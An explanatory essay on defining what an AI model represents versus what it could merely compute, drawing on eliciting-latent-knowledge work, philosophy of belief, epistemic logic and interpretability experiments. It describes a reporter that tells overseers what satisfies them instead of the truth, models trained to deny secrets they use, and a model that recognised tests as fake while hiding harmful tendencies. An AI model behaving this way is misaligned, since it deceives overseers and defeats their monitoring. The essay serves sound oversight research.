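# Represented and merely computable knowledge in AI models

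## Why an overseer needs a definition of what a model knows

An overseer is a person or organisation that has to judge whether an AI model's actions are safe, and would like to learn everything the model knows that bears on that question. A model represents a fact when an identifiable state of the model carries the fact and the rest of the computation can read that state. A fact is merely computable when the model could derive it from what it represents, but only by further computation that it has not done. The overseer needs a definition that settles whether the model knows only the facts it represents or also their consequences, and how many of those consequences count.

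Most of the models at issue are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Training sets the network's weights, often billions of numbers, which normally stay fixed afterwards. The activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes for each input. A fact can therefore be stored long-term in the weights or be present in the activations only while a computation runs.

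A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. For an input of a given length, it does the same amount of computation however hard the question is. A language model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps before its answer, which is called a chain of thought. Each step becomes input to later forward passes.

### The vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explained the oversight problem with a toy example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. An AI system guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault, which has too many sensors and actuators for anyone to work by hand. The system's central component is a predictor, which takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that the camera will show if the system carries those actions out. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, and another model learns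 to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then picks the actions whose predicted footage gets the best score from that model.

The score depends only on the camera footage. A sequence of actions that lets a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a picture of a diamond on a pedestal could therefore score as well as one that stops the thief at the door. Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and his co-authors did not want to rely on them, because a sufficiently elaborate plan might defeat any set of sensors. People would have to keep adding equipment to protect the diamond from their own security system.

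A more direct remedy, at least in principle, is to extract the predictor's latent knowledge, meaning what it knows but does not report. Suppose the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft. If it had treated the camera as working normally, it would have forecast an empty pedestal. Something inside it must therefore reflect the tampering, even though it outputs only a video of the diamond in place. To get at this knowledge, Christiano and colleagues proposed adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers people's questions, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

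Training the reporter is hard because people can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, and two very different reporters give the same answers in those situations. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer. If people mislabel some training examples, the human simulator even scores higher, since it copies their mistakes. When tampering is good enough to fool people, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

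To meet the standard for success, a solution must never give an answer that the model unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another. Christiano and his co-authors wrote that they had no formal definition of "know". They listed informal criteria, based on whether the model's computation uses the fact to predict well, and otherwise left the decision to human judgment. The lack of a definition did not worry them much, because every method they examined failed in cases where hardly anyone would dispute that the model knew better.

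That is a fair defence for people whose aim is to find flaws in proposals, because one clear failure is enough to sink a proposal. It does less for an overseer who wants assurance that a reporter leaves nothing out. Such an overseer has to rule on the unclear cases too, and the predictor's track record will not settle them. As Abram Demski pointed out in *ELK Thought Dump*, all that anyone knows about the predictor is that it predicts its observations well. Many different internal arrangements could produce the same good predictions. (Demski has a definition of his own, L-knowledge, which grades facts by how short and fast a program could read them off the model's computation.)

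Experimenters who search real language models for knowledge have met the same gap. Some of their methods use no labelled answers and rely instead on consistency, a property that knowledge ought to have, which means that a statement and its negation should not both come out true. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features unrelated to knowledge can satisfy the consistency condition behind one leading method. In the paper's experiments, such methods picked out whichever feature of the activations was most prominent. Consistency is evidently too weak to serve as a definition of knowledge.

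Others have chosen different working definitions. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, looked for patterns in activations that track the true state of the world even when the model's output is untrustworthy. Their test models made systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. In *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models*, the researchers planted the knowledge themselves. They trained models to apply a fact, such as a secret word or the user's gender, but deny knowing it when asked. Such a model's behaviour shows that it knows the secret, so no theory is needed to establish this. For the same reason, success at extracting planted secrets gives an overseer little information about facts that a model has never used.

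### What people can get out of a model

In 2020, Paul Christiano proposed a definition of accessible information that uses two rules to build up a set of facts.

The first rule is that a claim is accessible if people can check it directly, with the help of information that is already accessible. They can check what Alice will say next by waiting to hear it, but they cannot check what she is thinking. Experiments extend the rule somewhat, since a randomised trial gives at least probabilistic evidence about what Alice would do under various conditions, but only conditions that someone can create. Checking also comes in degrees, which Christiano simplified by asking only whether people could check a claim even once during training.

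Under the second rule, transfer, a fact Y is accessible if the simplest model that outputs some accessible fact X also outputs Y. For example, suppose people train a model to forecast the next minute, hour and day, all of which they can check. If the simplest model that does this well is an accurate physical simulation, running it for longer gives a forecast for next year. Christiano doubted that this sort of transfer would work in practice and left open whether long-range forecasts are accessible.

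Accessible information is then the smallest set closed under both rules, and everything outside that set is inaccessible. The definition needs the smallest set because the set of all facts is also trivially closed under the rules. Each fact in the smallest set can be reached through a chain of checks and transfers that begins with something people can check unaided.

A fact can stay outside the set even when a model has done nearly all the work of finding it, as Alice's thoughts show. The simplest good predictor of Alice's speech may well contain a detailed model of what goes on in her head, but it outputs only her words. Producing a sentence about her thoughts would require extra machinery to turn the internal model into a description, and Christiano called this missing piece the "last mile". A predictor with that machinery is more complex than one without it, so the transfer rule does not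 by itself provide the description.

In the vault example, the reporter is supposed to translate what the model knows into answers to people's questions. A human simulator skips that translation and predicts what a person would answer. Christiano had already described in 2020 how a model can replace the question people ask with the question of which answer will satisfy them. The model can access the answer to that second question, and it may have to learn less to give it than to translate its knowledge honestly.

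Whether people can get a fact out of a model is a separate question from whether the fact is in it. Next week's lottery numbers are accessible, because anyone can check them after the draw, but no model contains them now. Alice's thoughts are inaccessible, but a model of her speech may represent them in detail. What Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday is presumably inaccessible too, because no model contains that information. Christiano wrote of facts that a model "knows" but that people cannot easily access. He put "knows" in quotation marks but did not define it. An overseer who learns that a fact is inaccessible still has to find out whether the model contains anything worth eliciting.

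### Six examples

Definitions of a model's knowledge are easiest to compare on fixed cases. The six cases below range from a fact a model plainly stores to a fact it holds but never uses.

1. Stored fact: Ottawa is the capital of Canada. A language model picked this up in training, keeps it in its weights and produces it when someone asks. It is the easiest of the six, because the fact needs no working out and people can check the answer. The one wrinkle is that the model spends nearly all its time on inputs that have nothing to do with Canada. Stored facts are not always so forthcoming, either: *Inside-Out* is a study of whether language models hold more factual information in their parameters than they express in their outputs.

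2. Combined fact: the diamond is inside the vault. The predictor represents the diamond's position and it represents the vault's boundaries, but no state of it carries the fact that the one lies within the other. Christiano and colleagues imagined a predictor much like this, with a separate variable for what is at each point in space, next to a person who thinks in terms such as "inside the SmartVault" or "out of the country". The case is hard because the missing step is a mere comparison of coordinates, which makes it tempting to credit the predictor with the result, and yet the predictor has never made the comparison.

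3. Short calculation: 26 × 37 = 962. Suppose that a language model can multiply and has not yet worked out this product. A person would get there through 26 × 30 = 780 and 26 × 7 = 182, and then add the two. The difficulty is that the answer lies only a few steps off, so whether the model reaches it may depend on how much computation one allows before calling for an answer.

4. Infeasible calculation: the factors of RSA-2048. This is a 617-digit number, the product of two primes, which the company RSA Laboratories published as a challenge to anyone who could factor it. The number completely determines its factors, and plain trial division would find them, given vastly more time than anyone has. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains, problems that are all solvable in principle can still differ greatly in practical difficulty. (Christiano, Cotra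 and Xu made a similar point with an encrypted message that an AI system can see and cannot feasibly decipher.) What makes the case awkward for a definition is its likeness to 26 × 37. Both answers follow from facts that a model may represent, and the main difference is the amount of work.

5. Spread regularity: a chess program brings its queen out early, though no rule in it tells it to. The example comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had heard a programmer complain that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful, since an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But nothing in the program amounted to a statement of that aim. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, showed how this can happen. Imagine a program that considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to a more valuable one only when it finds no acceptable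 move. If its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are scarce in the opening, it will reach the queen far too soon. The case is hard because the description predicts the play well and yet there is no single state of the program that one could point to as carrying it.

6. Unused representation: what lies behind a screen that blocks the camera. In the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which review proposals for eliciting latent knowledge, a robber puts up a screen in front of the camera and plays a film of the room with the diamond in it. Suppose that the screen stays up for good, and that the predictor's activations nevertheless keep track of what happens behind it. The predictor needs to represent the screen in order to forecast the footage. It has no such need to represent the diamond, because the footage will be the same whether the diamond is there or not. So the fact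 is present in the model and makes no difference to its predictions, and that is what makes the case hard. The assumption that the screen stays up matters here: in one scenario in the 2021 report the fake screen later rips, and then the forecast does depend on what is behind it.

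## Stored beliefs, active beliefs and readiness to believe

At any given moment, people aren't thinking about most of what they know, much as a language model might know the capital of Canada while it is working on something else. Philosophers have standard terms for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes a man called Harry who thinks plaid ties are hideous but rarely has the thought in mind. When he does, he has an occurrent belief, one that is active at that moment. The rest of the time his belief is dispositional, which means that it stays in his memory and the right circumstances will bring it up. In the same way, we can truthfully say that a sleeping athlete runs a six-minute mile.

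Suppose someone asks Harry whether the word "hideous" has more letters than the word "tie". He says yes at once, though he has never thought about it. The philosopher Robert Audi drew a distinction that applies to this case in his 1994 paper *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe*. Someone with a dispositional belief already holds the belief and only has to retrieve it, while someone with a disposition to believe does not yet hold the belief but is ready to form it once the question comes up. The two phrases are easy to confuse, especially since some philosophers also use "dispositional" for beliefs that a person has never explicitly stored.

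Harry may answer questions about ties and about letters equally fast, so a questioner cannot tell from his answers whether he looked something up or worked it out. This is roughly the difference between a fact that an AI model represents and one that is merely computable, but readiness to believe is narrower than computability. A person who could reach an answer after a week of arithmetic is not ready to believe it in Audi's sense.

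### Zebras without overcoats

Philosophers often return to Daniel Dennett's example that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats. Nearly everyone agrees on hearing this, though hardly anyone had considered it before. The question is whether they already believed it.

People arguably already believed last week that zebras do not wear overcoats, since a zebra in an overcoat would have astonished them then as much as today. But if they believed that, they presumably also believed that zebras do not wear raincoats, do not carry umbrellas, and so on without end. In a similar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who believes that there are eight planets seems also to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. Nobody could store all of these beliefs separately.

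The problem is most pressing for representationalists, who think that believing something means having a mental representation of it. The representation also has to play the right role, so that the person can call it up when reasoning or deciding what to do. In the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version, the representations are sentences in an internal language of thought. Most people have no stored sentence about zebras and overcoats before somebody asks, so a strict representationalist should conclude that they don't have the belief until then.

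Many representationalists are less strict. They count a belief as explicit if the mind stores it, and as implicit if the person can swiftly derive it from something explicit, a criterion that goes back to Dennett. The belief that wild zebras don't wear overcoats then counts as implicit, because people can quickly derive it from what they have stored about wild animals and clothes. But this criterion blurs the boundary of belief, since swiftness comes in degrees and has no obvious cutoff. Dropping the demand for speed would be worse, because people would then believe everything that follows from their beliefs, a result known as logical omniscience. Audi's distinction allows a third answer, that people had only a disposition to believe the claim about zebras. This avoids the endless list of beliefs, but it implies that people did not believe something they would have found too obvious to mention.

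Some representationalists think that stored beliefs are more like maps than sentences. Moving a mountain north on a map also changes its distance from the coast, with no further inference. On this view, a person's picture of the solar system might represent all the facts about the number of planets at once. The predictor in the vault example might also store something like a map, but reading a map takes work, and the predictor has not yet compared the diamond's position with the walls.

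Dispositionalists hold that believing something consists in being ready to act and react in the right ways, regardless of what a person has stored. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote two well-known formulations. Robert Stalnaker held that to believe a claim is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that claim and one's other beliefs were true. Ruth Barcan Marcus held that a believer is disposed, given certain needs and circumstances, to act as if the claim were true. By either standard, people believed all along that zebras don't wear overcoats, since an illustrator who had to draw a herd last week would have drawn it without them.

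This view is appealing when nobody understands how the believer works inside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an alien who comes to Earth, becomes a tax lawyer and follows American football. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody has examined how his mind works. However, behaviour can be a poor guide when the believer has something to hide. A Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges were wrong might have done nothing to show it. Many dispositionalists now answer that private reactions also count, such as silent disapproval or unspoken conclusions. That seems right for the Muscovite. On this account, the overseer of a language model that conceals what it knows has to examine its internal computation as well as its outward behaviour.

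Eric Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* goes further than Stalnaker and Marcus by including dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as surprise, along with dispositions to act and think. It also allows for cases in between believing and not believing. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) discusses a person who sincerely says that the races are intellectually equal but often acts as though they were not. She makes the occurrent judgment that they are equal but has only some of the dispositions that believing it involves, and he thinks it is not quite right to say either that she believes in equality or that she does not.

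Audi's distinction fits awkwardly into any theory of this kind, because readiness to agree when asked is itself one of the dispositions that make up a belief. A dispositionalist could look instead at what happens when nobody asks. The belief about zebras guides the illustrator's hand without any question, whereas Harry's readiness to compare the lengths of two words may show up nowhere else. That gives a difference of degree, which is probably as much as the theory can offer. (Dispositionalists can also credit a system with a belief that no single state of it carries, as with the chess program that brings its queen out early.)

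### Beliefs in weights and activations

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers suggests that a neural network would have its occurrent attitudes in its activations and its dispositional ones in its weights. His example of a dispositional belief is that Paris is the capital of France, which he believes even when he is asleep. An active judgment that France has won more medals than Australia would be occurrent.

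This works well for the simplest of the six examples. The fact that Ottawa is the capital of Canada stays in the weights while the model processes a recipe or a legal contract, and it appears in the activations when a user asks about Canada.

Chalmers offered the mapping as a rough one while working toward a larger goal, which he calls thought logging. A thought logger would take in the computational facts about an AI system and list its beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. He noticed that the list might never end, because a system that believes one claim arguably also believes "this claim or that one" for any second claim. One remedy would be to log only active judgments, though an overseer would then miss everything the model has stored but is not currently using. Another would be to search for all attitudes that meet some criterion. If the search works by questioning the model,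 it could bring back Audi's problem, because a question may lead the model to form the belief that the log then records.

A more basic difficulty is that the weights store procedures as well as facts. A model that can multiply has a procedure in its weights for getting from 26 × 37 to 962, and it also has the capital of Canada stored there. Saying that something is "in the weights" therefore does not settle whether the model has a dispositional belief or only a disposition to believe. To settle that, someone would have to find out whether the network retrieves the answer or works it out.

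What looks like a stored fact can be closer to a procedure. Chalmers describes an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, a language model that completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researchers corrupted the activations for the words "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer gave this answer. They then restored the original activations at one place after another to see which ones brought the answer back. Apart from the activations just before the output, those in a middle layer mattered most. Researchers can then adjust that layer to make the model say "Rome". The altered model even advises people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would make the connection in both directions. However, a clumsy edit may create a one-way link that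 the original fact did not have, so the experiment does not show how the model stored the tower's location in Paris.

Facts in the prompt don't fit neatly on either side of the mapping. Suppose a user writes at the start of a long conversation that the key is in the chest, then talks about football for an hour. The weights have not changed, so on Chalmers's mapping the model has no dispositional belief about the key. The model did compute activations when it read the sentence, and language models commonly keep some of these for use in later steps, so the belief should be occurrent. But the fact may play no part in what the model writes about football, and may matter only when a question brings it up, like Harry's opinion of plaid ties.

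Some AI systems keep facts outside the network. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with text files of their observations and plans. In one experiment, each agent in a simulated town called Smallville had a file of memories, and the program fed the important ones into the language model when the agent planned its day. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a sentence in such a file the best candidate for an agent's belief. This is close to a literal version of the stored sentences that representationalists describe. The sentence is not stored in the model's weights, and it enters the activations only when the program loads it.

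Activations raise a separate problem, because a network can compute something that no later step reads, as with the diamond behind the screen that never comes down. Chalmers distinguishes two principles in theories of mental content. Under the information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with in the relevant conditions, such as those of training. Under the use principle, what a state represents depends on the processing and behaviour it causes. The activations that encode the diamond satisfy the first principle but not the second. Many theories now appeal to both, since neither seems to be enough alone. If an occurrent belief has to affect later processing or behaviour, then being present in the activations is not enough for one.

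### Tracks in the snow

There is also an objection to treating stored information as knowledge at all. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) points out that a person can learn which animals passed by from their tracks in the snow, although the snow knows nothing about wildlife. Dictionaries are similar. Getting correct answers from a language model therefore does not show that the model knows them.

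One thing the snow lacks is a part whose function is to keep track of animals. The philosopher Fred Dretske made this sort of function central to representation. His example is a kind of marine bacterium with internal magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. The magnets have the function of indicating a direction, and the bacterium follows it down, away from surface water that is too rich in oxygen. Dretske counted this as representation but not as belief, which he thought required many such systems working together, acquired partly through learning. A trained network differs from the snow much more than the bacterium does. Training shaped its internal states because they helped it predict, and later layers use many of them.

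Hofweber and colleagues grant all this for the sake of argument. Their main worry is that a representation counts as a belief only if truth is the standard it has to meet. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. A language model that has only been through its first stage of training, on large amounts of text, has the single task of assigning the right probabilities to the next word. If a false but simpler picture of the world helped it do so, nothing would be wrong with that picture by the standard of the task. On this argument, none of the model's internal states are beliefs, however well they represent the world. If human raters reward truthful answers in later training, truth may become part of the standard for the model's internal states, and those states can then be beliefs.

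The argument has the strange implication that the vault's predictor has no beliefs about the diamond, even if it models the theft in complete detail, because its only task is to forecast footage. An overseer would still want to extract that detail, just as a tracker reads footprints in snow even though snow has no beliefs. The argument matters more when the overseer wants to predict what a model will do, because information that nothing in the system uses doesn't indicate how the system will act.

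### Active states that a model can put into words

People can usually say what their occurrent beliefs are. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) investigated whether the same holds for a model's activations. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they looked for the internal states that a model can put into words, whether or not it does.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect what the model says later. Write $h_{\ell,t}$ for the list of activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ for the activations at the last layer and the same or a later position $t'$. The lens for that layer is then

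$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The fraction stands for the effect of a small change, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over positions and over 1,000 prompts. A state might lead to a word in one context for some incidental reason, so averaging is used to isolate its general tendency to make the model say that word. The lens turns the activations at a given moment into a ranked list of words that they dispose the model to say, now or later.

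In one demonstration, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted to five. Meanwhile, the lens picked up "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, and words related to introspection, such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". The readings were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. In the last few layers, they switched to the word the model was about to produce.

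Only a few of these word-related patterns are strongly active at a time. The J-space is the researchers' name for the states that combine a small number of them, and most of what the model represents lies outside it. When they suppressed the J-space, the model still produced fluent text, parsed its input and made many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. According to Anthropic's own summary of the work, recalling simple facts does not involve the J-space either. So a model may be able to answer "Ottawa" without the fact passing through the part of its processing that most resembles a person's conscious thinking. But once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent.

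These results suggest that Chalmers's mapping groups together activations that should be distinguished. Some are available for verbal report, but a much larger number affect the model's computation without being reportable. An overseer who relied on the model's reports would miss these.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, it covers only concepts that match a single token, a word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary. A list of words is also not a belief. Chalmers notes that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active could represent an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Single words can still be informative. In some safety tests, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", which the researchers took as signs that the model had recognised the test as artificial. When they removed those representations,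 harmful tendencies that the model had concealed could appear.

### How firmly a model holds an implanted fact

A stored belief should also affect more than the answer to one question. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this by planting 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Meta's openly available language model Llama 3.3 70B. The facts fell into four groups. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS. Others concerned earlier events. A third group made plausible-sounding technical claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The last group was blatantly false and included the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

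The researchers compared three ways of planting a fact in a model: stating it in the prompt, editing the weights directly, and training the model further on 40,000 artificial documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents. They then tested whether the model used the fact in tasks that didn't mention it. For example, a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F should write that temperature into the code for a smart oven and account for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Prompting and training on documents did well on these tests, except with the most absurd facts, but direct editing did poorly.

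The researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the false fact for four turns. Models that had the fact only from the prompt often gave it up, while those trained on documents mostly held on to it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason before it answers, up to 1,200 tokens of thinking did not consistently weaken the planted beliefs.

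The fictional background behind the documents included some of the false fact's implications, so the models may have retrieved some answers that look like inferences. They may have derived others from the stored fact. A more helpful comparison kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how different they were from each other. Models trained on paraphrases of the same description did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse when they had to apply the fact elsewhere. Evidently a model can store a claim well enough to repeat it and still make little use of it. A representationalist would say that such a claim is not fully a belief because it does not play the right role in reasoning, and a dispositionalist would say that too many of the dispositions are missing.

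In the gravity example, the model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it could identify the claim as false. This looks like one of Schwitzgebel's in-between cases, and an overseer who ran only one of the two tests would misjudge what the model believes.

Slocum and colleagues also examined the models with probes, which are small classifiers that read a fact from activations. They trained the first set on ordinary true and false statements. These probes mostly classified the planted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false, again except for the most absurd ones. The probes did the same for prompted facts, even though the models readily gave those up. An overseer therefore cannot use a standard truth probe to measure how firmly a model holds a claim.

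For a stricter test, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added to the test 20 facts they had not planted. They trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the one left out. The probes caught most of the planted falsehoods. But among the facts planted through documents, they missed every one about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. The probes' successes are also hard to interpret, because the artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. The researchers suspect that the probes relied on this difference, in which case the probes could detect a planted fact even if the model fully believed it.

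## Knowledge limited by the cost of computing it

No person is logically omniscient, yet the standard logic of knowledge implies that everyone is. The logic goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who in 1962 described an agent's knowledge in terms of the possibilities, or possible worlds, that the agent has not ruled out. Someone who sees rain through the window has ruled out every world in which it is dry outside, but not the worlds in which her train is late or those in which it is on time.

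If $W$ is the set of worlds that an agent has not ruled out, the agent knows a claim $\varphi$ when $\varphi$ is true in all of them:

$$K\varphi \iff \varphi \text{ is true in every world } w \in W.$$

Under the possible-worlds definition of knowledge, an agent knows every claim that follows from what it knows, however long the derivation, because that claim is true in every world where the known claims are true. The prime factors of RSA-2048 follow from ordinary arithmetic, so by this definition anyone who knows arithmetic also knows the factors. Klassen (2015), in *Resource-bounded inference with three-valued neighborhood semantics*, quotes Robert Stalnaker's objection that computation would make no sense as an activity for such an agent, which would have nothing left to work out.

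Computer scientists still use the logic, often with good reason. *Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern, Moses and Vardi, 1994) explains that the designer of a computer network can ascribe knowledge to its machines from the outside without expecting them to compute it. Problems arise when a machine has to act on what it knows. Suppose machine A keeps sending a message to machine B until A knows that B has received it. A third machine, C, then sends A something that it could only have sent after B got the message. By Hintikka's definition, A now knows that the message arrived. But a real program would rarely check for such evidence, so A keeps sending until B acknowledges receipt.

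Halpern and his co-authors call the kind of knowledge in Hintikka's logic implicit. A reporter that had to pass on all of a predictor's implicit knowledge would have to factor any number that appeared on camera.

### Weaker logics and awareness

Levesque's *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984) kept the standard logic for implicit belief and gave explicit belief, meaning what an agent actually holds to be true, a weaker logic. The weaker logic uses situations, which can leave some claims unsettled, instead of possible worlds. In Klassen's simplified version, a claim may be true, false or neither in a situation, and an agent explicitly believes every claim that is false in none of the situations it considers possible.

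An agent may believe that the alarm is on, and that either the alarm is off or the door is locked. It should conclude that the door is locked. But the agent can still consider possible a situation where the door is unlocked and the claim about the alarm is neither true nor false, because neither of its two beliefs is false in that situation. It can therefore fail to draw the conclusion.

This weakness lets a computer check in a reasonable time whether one explicit belief follows from another, at least for sentences in a certain standard form. Moshe Vardi pointed out that Levesque's agents still reason perfectly, but in relevance logic, and that real agents are probably no better at relevance logic than at classical logic. Levesque later thought the approach too weak in simple cases like the alarm, while a more expressive version sometimes required too much reasoning. Kaplan and Schubert (2000),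 in *A computational model of belief*, made a similar complaint about many logics of explicit belief. If someone believes that Fido is a terrier and that terriers are dogs, she clearly believes that Fido is a dog, but these logics cannot predict it.

*Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, which Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern published in full in 1988, starts instead from the idea that people need to be aware of a concept before they can have beliefs about it. Their logic of awareness adds to the possible worlds a list of the sentences that the agent is aware of. The agent explicitly believes a sentence if it believes it implicitly and the sentence is on the list.

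One can describe an agent with any limitations by choosing the list, but as Klassen notes, nothing in the logic determines what goes on it. To fill in the list for an AI model, an overseer would almost have to know already what the model knows. Awareness in the everyday sense is also too weak a condition. A person can consider the claim that the smaller factor of RSA-2048 ends in a 7. If the claim is true, she believes it implicitly and is aware of it, but she has no idea whether it is true.

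### What an agent can compute

Halpern, Moses and Vardi proposed that an agent knows a fact when it can compute that it knows it. They split the agent's state into its data, $\ell$, and the algorithm, $A$, that it uses to answer questions. Given a claim and the data, the algorithm returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent has algorithmic knowledge of $\varphi$, written $X\varphi$, when the answer is "Yes":

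$$X\varphi \iff A(\varphi, \ell) = \text{“Yes”}.$$

"No" means that the agent does not know the claim is true, which is different from knowing that it is false. "?" means that the algorithm cannot determine whether the agent knows the claim is true.

Halpern and colleagues require the algorithm an agent uses to answer a question to be part of the agent's own state. It is not enough that some algorithm gives the right answer, because for any yes-or-no question, either the algorithm that always says "Yes" or the one that always says "No" is right. An agent could run either of them, but would not know which to pick. Halpern and colleagues also distinguish sound algorithms, whose definite answers are never wrong, from those that make mistakes. An unsound algorithm produces beliefs, some of which may be false.

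Encryption shows why the distinction between implicit and algorithmic knowledge is useful. Two people receive the same encrypted message, but only one has the key. Both have implicit knowledge of what the message says, since what they received determines its contents, but only the person with the key has algorithmic knowledge of it. The key could count as part of that person's data or as part of the algorithm, and Halpern and his colleagues leave this choice to whoever applies the theory. The same ambiguity affects neural networks, whose weights hold both facts and procedures.

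The theory can also define awareness more precisely: an agent is aware of a claim if its algorithm gives a definite answer about it. For a sound algorithm, algorithmic knowledge is then the same as implicit knowledge plus awareness. But the theory doesn't limit how much work the algorithm may do. It assumes that the algorithm finishes within one round of the system's activity, and the modeler chooses the length of a round. With long enough rounds, an agent could know the factors of RSA-2048 by trial division.

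Kaplan and Schubert limit belief to what an agent can answer without conscious effort. People who can tell at once that 12 is not prime will usually say they have known this for years, even if they had never considered it. Most people have to think about whether 97 is prime, and will say afterwards that they worked it out. To capture this difference, Kaplan and Schubert give each agent a belief machine, which takes in new facts and answers queries automatically. The agent believes whatever the machine answers "yes" to. The agent may have other ways of reasoning, but their results become beliefs only once the agent feeds them into the machine.

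Klassen thinks a single cutoff is not enough, because how much effort an agent should make depends on the situation. Building on work by Levesque and others, Klassen uses an unlimited series of levels of effort. A claim belongs to a level if the agent could reach it with no more than that much effort. Unlike ordinary talk of belief, the levels are conditional, because they describe what an agent would believe after a given amount of effort.

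### How the question affects the answer

The cost of getting at information can also serve to define what a system represents explicitly. As *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) explains, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh distinguished a structural view, which looks at the form in which a system holds information, from a process view, which looks at how the system gets to it. In Kirsh (1990), *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, his own criterion is of the second kind. Information is explicit if the system can extract it in constant time, so that the number of steps does not grow with the size of the problem. (Psychologists often use "explicit" differently, for knowledge that a person can put into words.)

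On this criterion, a number written in digits explicitly represents whether it is even, since the last digit shows this however long the number is, but it does not explicitly represent its prime factors. The criterion is harder to apply to a single fact such as 26 × 37 = 962, because constant time is a property of a procedure that works on problems of many sizes, and any one calculation takes a fixed number of steps.

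Two questions about the same stored information can also take very different amounts of work to answer. Before people could search for telephone numbers online, computer hackers prized reverse phone books, which list entries by number instead of by name. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, point out that a reverse phone book contains exactly the same information as an ordinary one. The hackers wanted it because they often had a number and needed to know whose it was, and with an ordinary phone book they would have had to read through hundreds of pages.

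Human memory is similar. Elga and Rayo describe a man called Jack, who rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden. If someone mentions her name, he immediately says that she lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he groans and cannot remember. It seems wrong to say simply that Jack knows who lives there, and also wrong to say that he does not. Elga and Rayo instead describe him with an access table, which lists the information he can use under each condition:

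| Condition | Information Jack can use |
|---|---|
| He hears the name and has to give the apartment | Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H |
| He hears the apartment number and has to give the name | Nothing relevant |

An access table does not show how the agent produces the information. Elga and Rayo borrow Rohit Parikh's comparison to a customer who wants a book quickly and does not care whether the seller has it in a warehouse or prints it on demand. An entry in the table may therefore be a represented fact or one that the agent can compute quickly. This is a drawback for an overseer who wants to find the fact by looking inside a model. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* similarly distinguishes explanations of limited access based on beliefs divided between different states from those based on how a mind processes its representations.

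Access tables still describe some odd behaviour of language models well. The edited GPT-J, for example, linked the Eiffel Tower to Rome in one direction only. An access table gives each direction its own row, so nobody has to decide whether the model "really" believes the claim. But someone has to choose the conditions that define the rows. If every wording of a question has its own row, the table only lists the model's responses and explains nothing. Elga and Rayo want conditions narrow enough to capture the agent's behaviour and broad enough to describe it systematically.

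Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, use the tables to solve a problem about obvious inferences. It seems reasonable to require people to see the obvious consequences of their beliefs, but not the others. Now take a proof in which each step obviously follows from the last, and let $q(A)$ be someone's confidence in a claim $A$. If she must be at least as confident in each step as in the one before, then

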